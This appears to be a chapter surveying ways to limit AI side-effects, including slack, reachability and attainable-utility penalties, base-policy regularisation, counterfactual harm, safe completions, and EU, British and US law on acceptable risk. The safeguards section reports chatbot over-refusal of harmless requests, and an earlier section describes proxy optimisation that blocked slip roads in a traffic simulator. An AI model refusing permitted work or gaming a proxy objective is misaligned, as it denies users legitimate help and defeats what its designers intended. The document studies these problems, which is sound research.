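Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, developed the slack method for machines whose side-effects are discovered after release. In their main example, a robot pushes a box across a room as fast as it can, but its model leaves out the fact that this dirties a rug. They prefer slack to a penalty because delivery time and the cost of cleaning have different units, and because a penalty takes careful tuning and may not guarantee performance on the main task. An owner can also understand a slack of "up to 15% slower" without knowing how the software works.

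The robot first gathers feedback about which actions do harm, then trains a model to predict the harm of actions it has no feedback on. When it plans a route, it works out the best it could do on its task and keeps only the actions that fall short of that by no more than (1 − γ)δ, where δ is the total slack allowed. Among those, it picks the least harmful. Because the discount factor, γ, gives later steps less weight, the weighted losses over the whole task add up to no more than δ. With γ at 0.95, each action may use up one-twentieth of the slack. The method is called lexicographic because it ranks the objectives strictly, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then by their second.

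To find the least slack that avoids the harm completely, the software bans every harmful action, plans again and takes the difference between the two plans' costs. If the fastest route takes 20 seconds and the fastest clean route takes 23, the slack is 3 seconds. In the researchers' tests, the slack was typically no more than 15% of the task's expected cost. If a rug covers the whole floor, no amount of slack can avoid the harm, and the owner has to choose how much slack to allow.

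The method uses all the slack it is allowed, even when doing so prevents little extra harm. If the video service raised its slack from 12% to 24%, it would move from C to D and lose six minutes a day to prevent two sessions. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A company can guard against it by calculating the harm at several levels of slack before choosing one.

The researchers tested the method on simulated 15-by-15 grids, using the box-pushing robot and a car that splashed pedestrians when it drove fast through puddles, and it reduced harm in both. The robot needed the fewest examples when a person corrected it as it worked, but that person had to watch constantly. Demonstrations were less reliable because they contained no information about places the demonstrator hadn't visited. The robot also learned badly when its description of the room left out the floor surface.

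In the comparison, a penalty for harm did worse than slack when the software had to learn about the harm from feedback. With a perfect model of the harm, the penalty did much better, sometimes about as well as the best possible plan. The result therefore partly reflects how well the software could measure harm, and doesn't show that slack is better in general.

Sometimes people can improve the available choices instead of trading between them. The same researchers describe "environment shaping", in which a person makes a small change to the surroundings, such as removing the rug. The change is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs its drawbacks, and it can eliminate harms that the robot could not avoid by any route.

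An earlier survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues warns against using slack for safety-critical harms, because the method puts the task first. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several machines whose actions do harm only in combination. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that the few existing lexicographic methods for systems that learn by trial and error were rules of thumb without theoretical guarantees, and that some could fail to reach the goal at all. The paper proposes fixes. A company choosing among four tested settings doesn't have this problem, because it can read the answer from a table.

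### Penalties for lost options

Penalty weights, caps and slack all require someone to have listed the harm. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) points out that caps replace the difficulty of writing a good objective with that of writing good constraints. Some researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty that would discourage harms nobody thought of.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from two examples. A robot crossing a room can break a vase or walk round it, and a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would save the vase but prevent the omelette. They instead give the robot, at each step, a total reward of

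*r* − β*d*

where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the robot has disturbed the world from some baseline, and β is the price of disturbance. Walking round the vase costs little time, so a moderate penalty is enough to protect it. The reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the broken eggs.

Relative reachability measures disturbance as the average loss in the robot's ability to reach each possible state of the world. Suppose the robot could reach all 100 states of a tiny world by default. If breaking the vase puts 40 of them permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.4, without anyone having to tell the robot that vases matter. A cruder measure, based only on whether the robot could return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

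The baseline turned out to be difficult to choose. The researchers built small grid worlds to expose the mistakes:

- If the baseline is the starting state, the robot tries to stop the world from changing. In a conveyor-belt restaurant, it took a dish off the belt so that a customer could not eat it.
- If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, the robot may undo its own good work. It earned its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken without it.
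- If each action is compared with doing nothing at that moment, the robot avoided both mistakes in these tests. But for a car on a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, so spilling coffee in the car would carry no penalty.

The researchers also chose β using information that a real deployer would lack. For every penalty, they tried values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best on a hidden score of what the designer truly wanted. They describe the worlds as simplistic proofs of concept and note that the exact calculation is impractical for anything more complex.

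Attainable utility preservation is a related method that measures how well the robot could still pursue other goals, rather than which states it could still reach. It penalises the average change in the robot's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method produced cautious behaviour in toy worlds even when the auxiliary goals were random. A plausible reason is that breaking things makes many goals harder to achieve, including the one the designer forgot to specify.

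*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. The agent builds or removes patterns of cells and can damage fragile green cells while doing so. The method used a single auxiliary goal, which software generated from random exploration. The table compares this agent with one trained the same way but without a penalty.

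| Task | Side-effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a still world | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

The attainable-utility penalty scaled to a much larger world and sometimes helped the agent with its task, but its results were uneven. An agent with a simple penalty on any change from the starting state did less damage in two of the still worlds, though in the world where new cells appeared it wandered about and usually earned nothing. The weight on the attainable-utility penalty mattered here too, and the agent stopped moving when the researchers raised it far enough.

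Schimpf and Fluri argue in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that methods for penalising side-effects are not ready for use outside simulations. The software has to learn its penalty by exploring, and can do damage while it learns. The methods also assume that the software can observe the whole state of the world, or at least predict the delayed effects of its actions, and they can't tell a large good effect from a large bad one. These are arguments, not experimental results, but the tests in small simulated environments do little to answer them.

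Several of the penalties preserve the machine's own ability to complete tasks. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues argue that designers need to consider effects on other people explicitly. In the video service, for example, the ranking model can still show every clip it could show before, even after a false accusation has ruined a man's reputation. A penalty on the model's own lost options would therefore be zero.

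### Staying close to a trusted policy

If a company already has a system it trusts more than the new one, such as the old newest-first feed, it can optimise the new system for the proxy while penalising behaviour that was rare under the old one. Laidlaw and colleagues explain when this should work.

The trusted system is called the base policy. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true objective in the situations that the base policy produces. For example, under ordinary human driving, a higher average speed usually means shorter journey times. But when software optimised average speed in a traffic simulator, its cars blocked the slip roads. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely, but the drivers waiting to join it never reached their destinations. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so the correlation gave no information about what would happen if cars did.

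Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and the true objective under the base policy. If both gains are in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the new policy behaves from the base policy. It is the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the actions the new policy takes, minus one. The penalty grows quickly when the new policy does something the base policy rarely did.

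Suppose the correlation for the video service is 0.8. One change to the feed raises the share of cookery clips from 20% to 40%, and another raises the share of cliffhanger clips from 1% to 21%. If each kind scores two standard deviations above the average of all other clips, both changes raise the proxy by 0.4. For cookery, χ² is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.3, so viewers gain at least 0.125. For cliffhangers, χ² is about 4 and the penalty is about 1.2, so the formula guarantees only that viewers lose no more than about one standard deviation. The old feed included too few cliffhangers to show whether viewers were glad to have watched them.

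Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of traffic, pandemic lockdown policy and insulin treatment for diabetes, and on a language model trained on human preferences. The table gives scores on the true objective (higher is better) when differences in both actions and the situations they lead to are penalised. For the language model, this is the same as penalising differences in its answers.

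| Setting | Base policy | Proxy optimised freely | Proxy with penalty | True objective optimised directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

In every case, optimising the proxy without the penalty gave worse results than the base policy, and adding the penalty made them better than the base policy. In traffic and insulin treatment, the improvement was about 85% of that achieved by optimising the true objective directly. In the pandemic case it was only about 11%, perhaps because good policies there were unlike the base policy.

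In the insulin simulation, penalising only differences in individual actions failed to improve on the base policy. The proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time took almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. For a video feed, comparing outcomes as well as actions would mean comparing how much sleep viewers get under each policy and which clips they see.

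The results use the penalty strength that worked best, which a deployer could identify only by measuring the true objective. To use the formula, the video service would have to survey enough viewers of the old feed to estimate the correlation. The method also preserves any harm the base policy already did. If the newest-first feed regularly spread false accusations, a new feed that stayed close to it could keep spreading them.

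### Harm that an average conceals

The measures of harm so far have been totals or averages. Richens, Beard and Thompson show in *Counterfactual harm* that two actions with the same average result can do different amounts of harm. They compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients.

| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cured by the treatment | 60 | 80 |
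| Unaffected by it | 40, of whom 20 die | 0 |
| Killed by it | 0 | 20 |
| Survivors | 80 | 80 |
| Saved who would have died | 30 | 40 |
| Killed who would have lived | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments raise the number of survivors from 50 to 80, but 10 of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without treatment. Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

The counterfactual measure compares each person's outcome with what would have happened to that person under a default action, such as no treatment. If *U* is how well off the person is, then

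harm = expected value of max(0, *U* under the default − *U* under the action)

Benefit is defined the same way with the two terms swapped, and the average effect of an action is its benefit minus its harm. A decision-maker who wants to give harm extra weight can maximise *U* − λ × harm. At λ = 0, one life lost cancels one life saved. At λ = 1, an action has to save two people for each one it kills, so treatment 1 is better.

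Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. Richens and colleagues imagine an assistant managing an investment that might lose money even if the assistant does nothing. A risk-averse assistant might shrink or cancel the investment to make the return more predictable, and would never choose a trade that adds a certain $10, because that doesn't reduce the risk. A harm-averse assistant compares the result with what would have happened if it had left the investment alone. It never reduces the expected return, and can choose the $10 because that makes its client better off in every case.

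The drug example uses aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, and a model fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average improvement in symptoms was 19.3 mg a day. With a strong aversion to harm (λ = 100), the best dose was 17.3 mg. Doses near the maximum had almost the same average benefit but very different expected harm. A lower dose could reduce expected harm by 50% for a 0.2% loss of average benefit, or by 90% for a 2% loss.

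"Harm" in this example counts only patients whose symptoms would be worse on the drug than without it. It leaves out any other effects the drug might have, such as weight gain. A harm measure can therefore miss effects that matter, just as a proxy objective can. The calculation shows how to weigh a harm once someone has defined it, and isn't a guide to prescribing.

The measure also depends on how the same person would fare both with and without treatment, and nobody can observe both. In the first example, a perfect trial would show 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it. Those figures fit a treatment that kills nobody who would have lived without it, but they also fit one that kills 20 such people for every 100 patients treated. To tell which is true, a researcher needs a causal model of how the treatment works, although trial data can set an upper limit on the harm.

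Someone must also choose the default against which harm is measured. A harm that is large compared with no treatment may disappear when compared with standard care. Under a rival definition, an action is harmful if it leaves someone below a fixed standard and another action would not have. Richens and colleagues argue that this definition can count harmless actions as harmful and is impractical for all but simple models. Their own definition is still open to dispute, since philosophers disagree about what counts as harm.

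Suppose one setting of the video service reduces every viewer's sleep by two minutes. Another gives 80% of viewers ten extra minutes of sleep, while the other 20% lose fifty minutes each. Both reduce average sleep by two minutes, but the average counterfactual harm is two minutes per viewer under the first setting and ten under the second. A penalty based on average sleep loss would treat the settings as equal.

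### When the safeguard does harm

Safeguards can have side-effects too. The bedtime reminders, for example, kept people watching. A more common example is what researchers call over-refusal, in which chatbots trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuse some harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer.

Researchers measure over-refusal by sending a model prompts that people have checked are safe and counting the refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 962 prompts from the OR-Bench test and 214 from XSTest, and counted both open refusals and evasive answers. *PowerBench* (2026) reports that, in the research behind these tests, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more safe ones. A model's low rate of dangerous answers may therefore come partly from refusing too many requests, including safe ones.

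Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 90% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 900 malicious and 9,990 harmless ones, or about 11 harmless requests for each malicious one. That trade-off may be acceptable if the filter prevents poisonings but not if it prevents rude jokes. A company that counts only dangerous answers gives no weight to the harmless requests it wrongly refuses.

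Retraining a model to refuse less would not stop a provider's separate screening program from blocking requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models in August 2026 on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, including 5,914 harmless prompts. It reports that the classic over-refusal tests are close to saturated, which suggests that these models now refuse few of the prompts in them. The study logged blocks by providers' screening programs separately from refusals by the models.

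OpenAI has tried to reduce both dangerous answers and needless refusals by changing what it trains its models to judge. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that the company's earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer fully or refuse. This made them sensitive to wording. The model o3 fully answered a neutrally worded request for the electrical details of igniting a firework composition from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information. Either request could have come from a bomber or a firework technician.

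"Safe completions", a training method OpenAI introduced in GPT-5, scores the answer instead. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest alternatives. The score *h* measures how helpful the answer is, and *s* measures how well it follows the safety policy. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. The scores below are invented.

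| Answer | Helpfulness (*h*) | Safety (*s*) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Safe general guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Detailed answer that slightly breaks the policy | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

A bare refusal gets little reward, so the formula rewards finding a safe way to help. A severe violation gets no reward however helpful the answer is, which works like a cap on how severe a violation can be. For mild violations, however, extra helpfulness can raise the reward by more than the violation lowers it, as in the last row. Whether training produces such answers depends on how heavily the safety score penalises borderline cases.

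OpenAI compared the two approaches on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. When the models differed only in their safety training, safe completions made the model safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. The remaining failures were less severe, and the answers were more helpful. A comparison of o3 with GPT-5 gave similar results, although those models differ in many other ways.

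The evidence has some limits. OpenAI set the policy, chose the prompts and supplied the AI graders, though human reviewers also checked answers. It averaged helpfulness only over answers that the graders judged safe, so the average leaves out any help in answers that broke the policy. OpenAI had also changed its policy on illegal activity, from judging whether the user wanted advice on wrongdoing to judging whether the answer would make wrongdoing materially easier. A broad account of how car thieves work is now acceptable, but detailed instructions are not. Some of the gain in helpfulness for ChatGPT users may come from this new value judgement rather than the training method.

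Safe completions also leave legitimate users with some of the burden. GPT-5 declined to give the firework figures and instead suggested safety standards, the manufacturer's data and a checklist for suppliers. This is more useful to a licensed technician than a bare refusal, but the technician still has to get the figures elsewhere. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on safer and more informative answers. Its own method makes refusals more constructive but does not change which requests the model refuses, so it could make wrongly refused users less frustrated without reducing the number of harmless requests refused.

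## What the law requires, forbids and leaves to judgement

For some systems, the law restricts a company's choice of penalty, cap or slack by setting a limit on harm or a procedure for finding one. The limit is seldom a number, so somebody has to judge whether a particular harm falls within it. The company usually judges first, and a regulator or court can overrule it later.

| Rule | What it requires | Who judges first | Who can overturn the judgement |
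|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Reduce risk until what remains is acceptable | The provider | National authorities, then courts |
| British health and safety law | Reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable | The employer | Safety regulators and criminal courts |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Assess and mitigate risks to users and society | The platform | The European Commission, then EU courts |
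| US disparate-impact law | Give up a practice if a less discriminatory one would serve | The employer, landlord or lender | Courts, and agencies that still enforce the rule |
| Negligence | Take reasonable care | The company | A judge or jury, then appeal courts |

The law forbids a few uses of AI whatever their benefits. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Act's four tiers of systems, from minimal to unacceptable risk. The unacceptable tier, which is forbidden, includes AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A feed that only ranks clips by predicted viewing time would probably not fall into this tier. Most disputes about side-effects concern systems that the law allows on conditions.

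### Europe's duty to reduce risk

Article 9 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that affect access to jobs, education and essential services. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026. Providers must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate the risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse. They must add any risks that appear in data collected after release, then adopt measures against the risks identified. The process continues for as long as the system is in use.

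The measures come in a fixed order:

1. Eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add controls for the risks that design can't eliminate.
3. Give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

If a provider sold the health-cost software to a European public hospital, the software would probably count as high-risk. The provider would first have to consider changing the software's target from spending to health. It could then add a clinical review of patients just below the threshold, and finally warn the hospital that the scores understate some patients' needs. It could not rely on the warning alone if a better target was available. Doctors at the American hospital corrected very little of the software's bias, which supports this order.

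Providers must also test the system before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand. They must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't define "acceptable" or name the judge. Since the duty falls on the provider, the provider judges first, and for most of the listed uses it also certifies its own compliance. National market-surveillance authorities can demand its records, order it to change or withdraw the system, and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They can also require action on a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

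Article 9 does not yet apply, so no authority has enforced it. Its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law passed that year, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

### "Technically feasible" or "reasonable"

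The Commission's original 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, call this unworkable because a provider can always add one more precaution. They point to medical devices, where the Commission had insisted that manufacturers reduce risk without regard to economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where manufacturers should stop. The rule also encouraged manufacturers to hide how they weighed costs. Some consultants advised those who wanted to consider costs to "create a separate document for that purpose".

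A precaution that reduces risk can also make a system less useful. An electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current, is less dangerous at low power, but below a certain level it doesn't work. The European Parliament wanted providers to show that residual risks were "reasonably judged to be acceptable". Fraser and Bello y Villarino supported this approach because it would make the trade-off between risk and usefulness visible.

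The final Act contains parts of both approaches. It includes Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" but omits "reasonably" before "judged to be acceptable". Another paragraph limits the whole article to risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through design, development or technical information.

Legal scholars disagree about the result. On one reading, a provider must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents. Supporters of this reading note that the Act also aims to promote innovation. Supporters of the stricter reading note that "technically feasible" does not refer to money, and that the legislators had the chance to add an express test of reasonableness to the acceptability judgement but did not. The Act also contains little about a system's benefits, so it is doubtful that a provider may use them to justify a higher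 residual risk.

The disagreement matters only for expensive precautions. The manufacturer of the health-cost software changed only the model's target, so both readings would probably require a provider to do the same. The readings could differ on whether a provider must follow patients for ten years to measure their health directly, which would be feasible but could be enormously expensive.

The requirement is also limited to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate through design or information. Read literally, this excludes a danger that neither could reasonably reduce, even though it may be the worst danger the system poses. A court could avoid this result by holding that the *overall* residual risk must still be acceptable, but the text does not settle whether that is the correct reading.

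### Britain's "reasonably practicable" test

British law openly takes cost into account but gives it less weight than safety. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers, and the public affected by their work, so far as is reasonably practicable. Engineers call this keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

The usual interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal compared the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In a criminal trial, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

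The Health and Safety Executive, the main workplace regulator, has also published numerical guidelines for the risk of death:

| Annual risk of death to an individual | How the regulator treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
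| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

Suppose a factory exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to an annual risk of death of 1 in 100,000. That risk is in the middle band, and the expected number of deaths is 0.1 a year. A safeguard that removes the risk costs £500,000 a year. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the safeguard is worth £200,000 a year and fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the factory must pay up to £600,000 a year, so it has to install the safeguard.

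No statute sets that multiple at three. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that some risk managers use a higher one for larger risks. Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested the ALARP test as a compromise for the AI Act because it takes cost into account but resolves doubts in favour of precaution. The European Commission had sued Britain in the EU's Court of Justice, arguing that the phrase "reasonably practicable" gave workers too little protection, but it lost in 2007.

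The numerical limits were designed for the risk of death, mostly from industrial hazards. They can't be used to decide how much lost sleep is tolerable in the hypothetical video service's users, and a limit on each person's risk doesn't restrict how many people a company may expose to it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles for driverless cars to aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. That standard excludes drunk and reckless drivers, who are included in the human average in Waymo's crash comparisons. A car could therefore be safer than that average and still fall short of the British standard.

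### Europe's duty to assess and mitigate

The EU requires large online platforms to investigate their own side-effects. The strictest duties in its Digital Services Act apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to minors and to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and to consider how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires them to mitigate those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

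An independent auditor checks each platform's compliance every year. The Commission can reject the platform's judgement and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and the platform can challenge the decision in the EU courts.

With only two million regular viewers, the invented video service would be exempt from Articles 34 and 35. It would still have to let anyone report illegal content, so it could not require the falsely accused man to open an account before complaining.

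In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive, objecting to its autoplay, infinite scroll and highly personalised recommendations. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission was concerned a constant supply of new clips could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". Its owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, 6% of which would be about $11 billion.

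In July the Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission told their owner, Meta, to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face a fine of up to $12 billion.

The latest finding, on 6 November, concerns what TikTok's feed selects. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches clips about sadness, isolation or body image is shown more and more of them. Officials called the finding the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommender, according to Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (2026). TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells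 TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The company can examine the Commission's evidence and respond before any final decision.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, in which the company acknowledged part of the problem itself, that repeated viewing of permitted clips can harm wellbeing. TikTok put this harm in a broad category with extended use and social comparison, and gave the whole category a single set of ratings: medium-high for severity, likely for probability and medium for residual risk.

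TikTok's main safeguard is software that breaks up runs of similar clips. But Isola points out that the company supported its rating of the remaining risk with figures on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those figures can't show whether the safeguard works, because a teenager who watches ten permitted clips about loneliness in a row may still be harmed even though TikTok has removed nothing. A better test would randomly switch the safeguard on or off and count how many such clips users receive in a row. The assessment also doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok will tolerate, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has met its own standard.

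Isola expects the EU's Digital Fairness Act to add to these duties. The Act may require traders to give consumers effective controls to turn off features such as autoplay. If it applied to traders of every size, it would also cover smaller companies like the video service.

### America's duty to prefer a less discriminatory alternative

American disparate-impact law can make a neutral-looking practice illegal because of its effects, without proof that anyone intended to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements excluded Black workers and had no demonstrated connection with doing the job well. Congress wrote the rule into employment law in 1991. A case has three steps:

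1. The worker shows that a particular practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even then, the worker wins by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refused to adopt it.

Different laws cover health care, but the health-cost software shows how the third step could work. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The manufacturer could reply that predicting cost serves a programme meant partly to save money. The patients could then point to the revised target, which removed 84% of the measured gap.

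An alternative may serve the original objective less well. In the same researchers' tests, a model trained to predict illness found fewer of the expensive patients than one trained to predict spending, which would be a loss for a hospital trying to control costs. In 1989 the Supreme Court said that an alternative had to be equally effective, but in 1991 Congress told courts to return to the earlier law on alternatives. It is still unclear how much less effective an alternative can be before an employer may reject it.

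The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the rule. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority the law allowed. In December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact regulations for programmes that receive federal money. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private citizens could not sue under those regulations, so the repeal removed the main way of enforcing them.

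A president can't repeal a statute, however, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under federal employment law. The Supreme Court recognised similar claims in housing in 2015. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact regulations in December 2025, and since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Enforcement now depends more on state officials and on private claimants, who may never see the model used to reject them.

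The provider may be liable as well as the deployer. In 2024 a federal judge allowed a rejected job applicant to sue Workday, which supplies applicant-screening software, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Most of these duties apply before or during a system's use, whereas negligence law usually applies after somebody has been hurt. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm by that failure.

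Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss, the defendant should take the precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and would prevent 30 injuries, each causing $100,000 of harm. It would avoid $3 million of harm, so the company has a duty to take it. The table shows how the result changes if the same $2 million prevents fewer injuries. In the British column, a cost is assumed to be grossly disproportionate if it is more than three times the benefit.

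| Injuries prevented | Harm avoided | Hand formula | Reasonably practicable | As far as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $3 million | Required | Required | Required |
| 10 | $1 million | Not required | Required | Required |
| 1 | $100,000 | Not required | Not required | Required |

The formula should apply to each additional precaution, not only to the precautions as a package. If a $500,000 warning system prevents 25 of the 30 injuries and a $1.5 million upgrade prevents the other five, the package passes, but the upgrade fails on its own because it avoids only $500,000 of harm.

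The burden of taking precautions includes lost usefulness as well as money. Fraser and Bello y Villarino list four factors in common-law negligence: the likelihood of harm, its severity, the cost of precautions and their effect on the value of the activity. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths but make cars nearly useless.

Courts seldom calculate whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent, because they rarely have reliable figures. Judges normally instruct juries on "reasonable care" instead. Courts and juries also assess the precaution after the injury, when it is easy to overestimate how predictable the harm was. A company that recorded its estimates and reasons before release has better evidence that its decision was reasonable at the time. That record can also count against the company if it shows that the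 company ignored a cheap and effective fix.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will let Europeans claim compensation for harm caused by defective software, including AI, without proving carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, and the manufacturer can then try to disprove it.

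### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury applied negligence law to the design of social media. The claimant, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or KGM, said that a childhood addiction to social media had made her mental health problems worse. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

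The plaintiff's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which they said led to longer and less intentional use. They chose this approach partly because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online companies from liability for what other people post. YouTube argued that it was a video service, not social media.

In June the trial judge denied a new trial and, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports, refused to overturn the verdict. Both companies appealed in July. The $6 million is trivial for either of them, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. A jury verdict doesn't bind other courts, so this one matters mainly because it shows companies and claimants how such a case can end.

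### What the New Mexico judge declined to order

New Mexico won a larger sum in its suit against Meta, also in March. A jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties after finding that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and had hidden information about the sexual exploitation of children on its services. In the second phase of the case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution.

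On 6 August, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day (ABC News, *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026). Meta must also display warnings, restrict its AI chatbots, hide "like" counts and improve its age checks. The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new features. Meta said it would appeal. New Mexico's $25 billion privacy judgment belongs to a separate case.

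The judge did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations, the features at the centre of the argument about addiction. His reason was that other platforms use them too, so an order against Meta alone would put it at a disadvantage. He did not base the decision on a finding that the features were safe.

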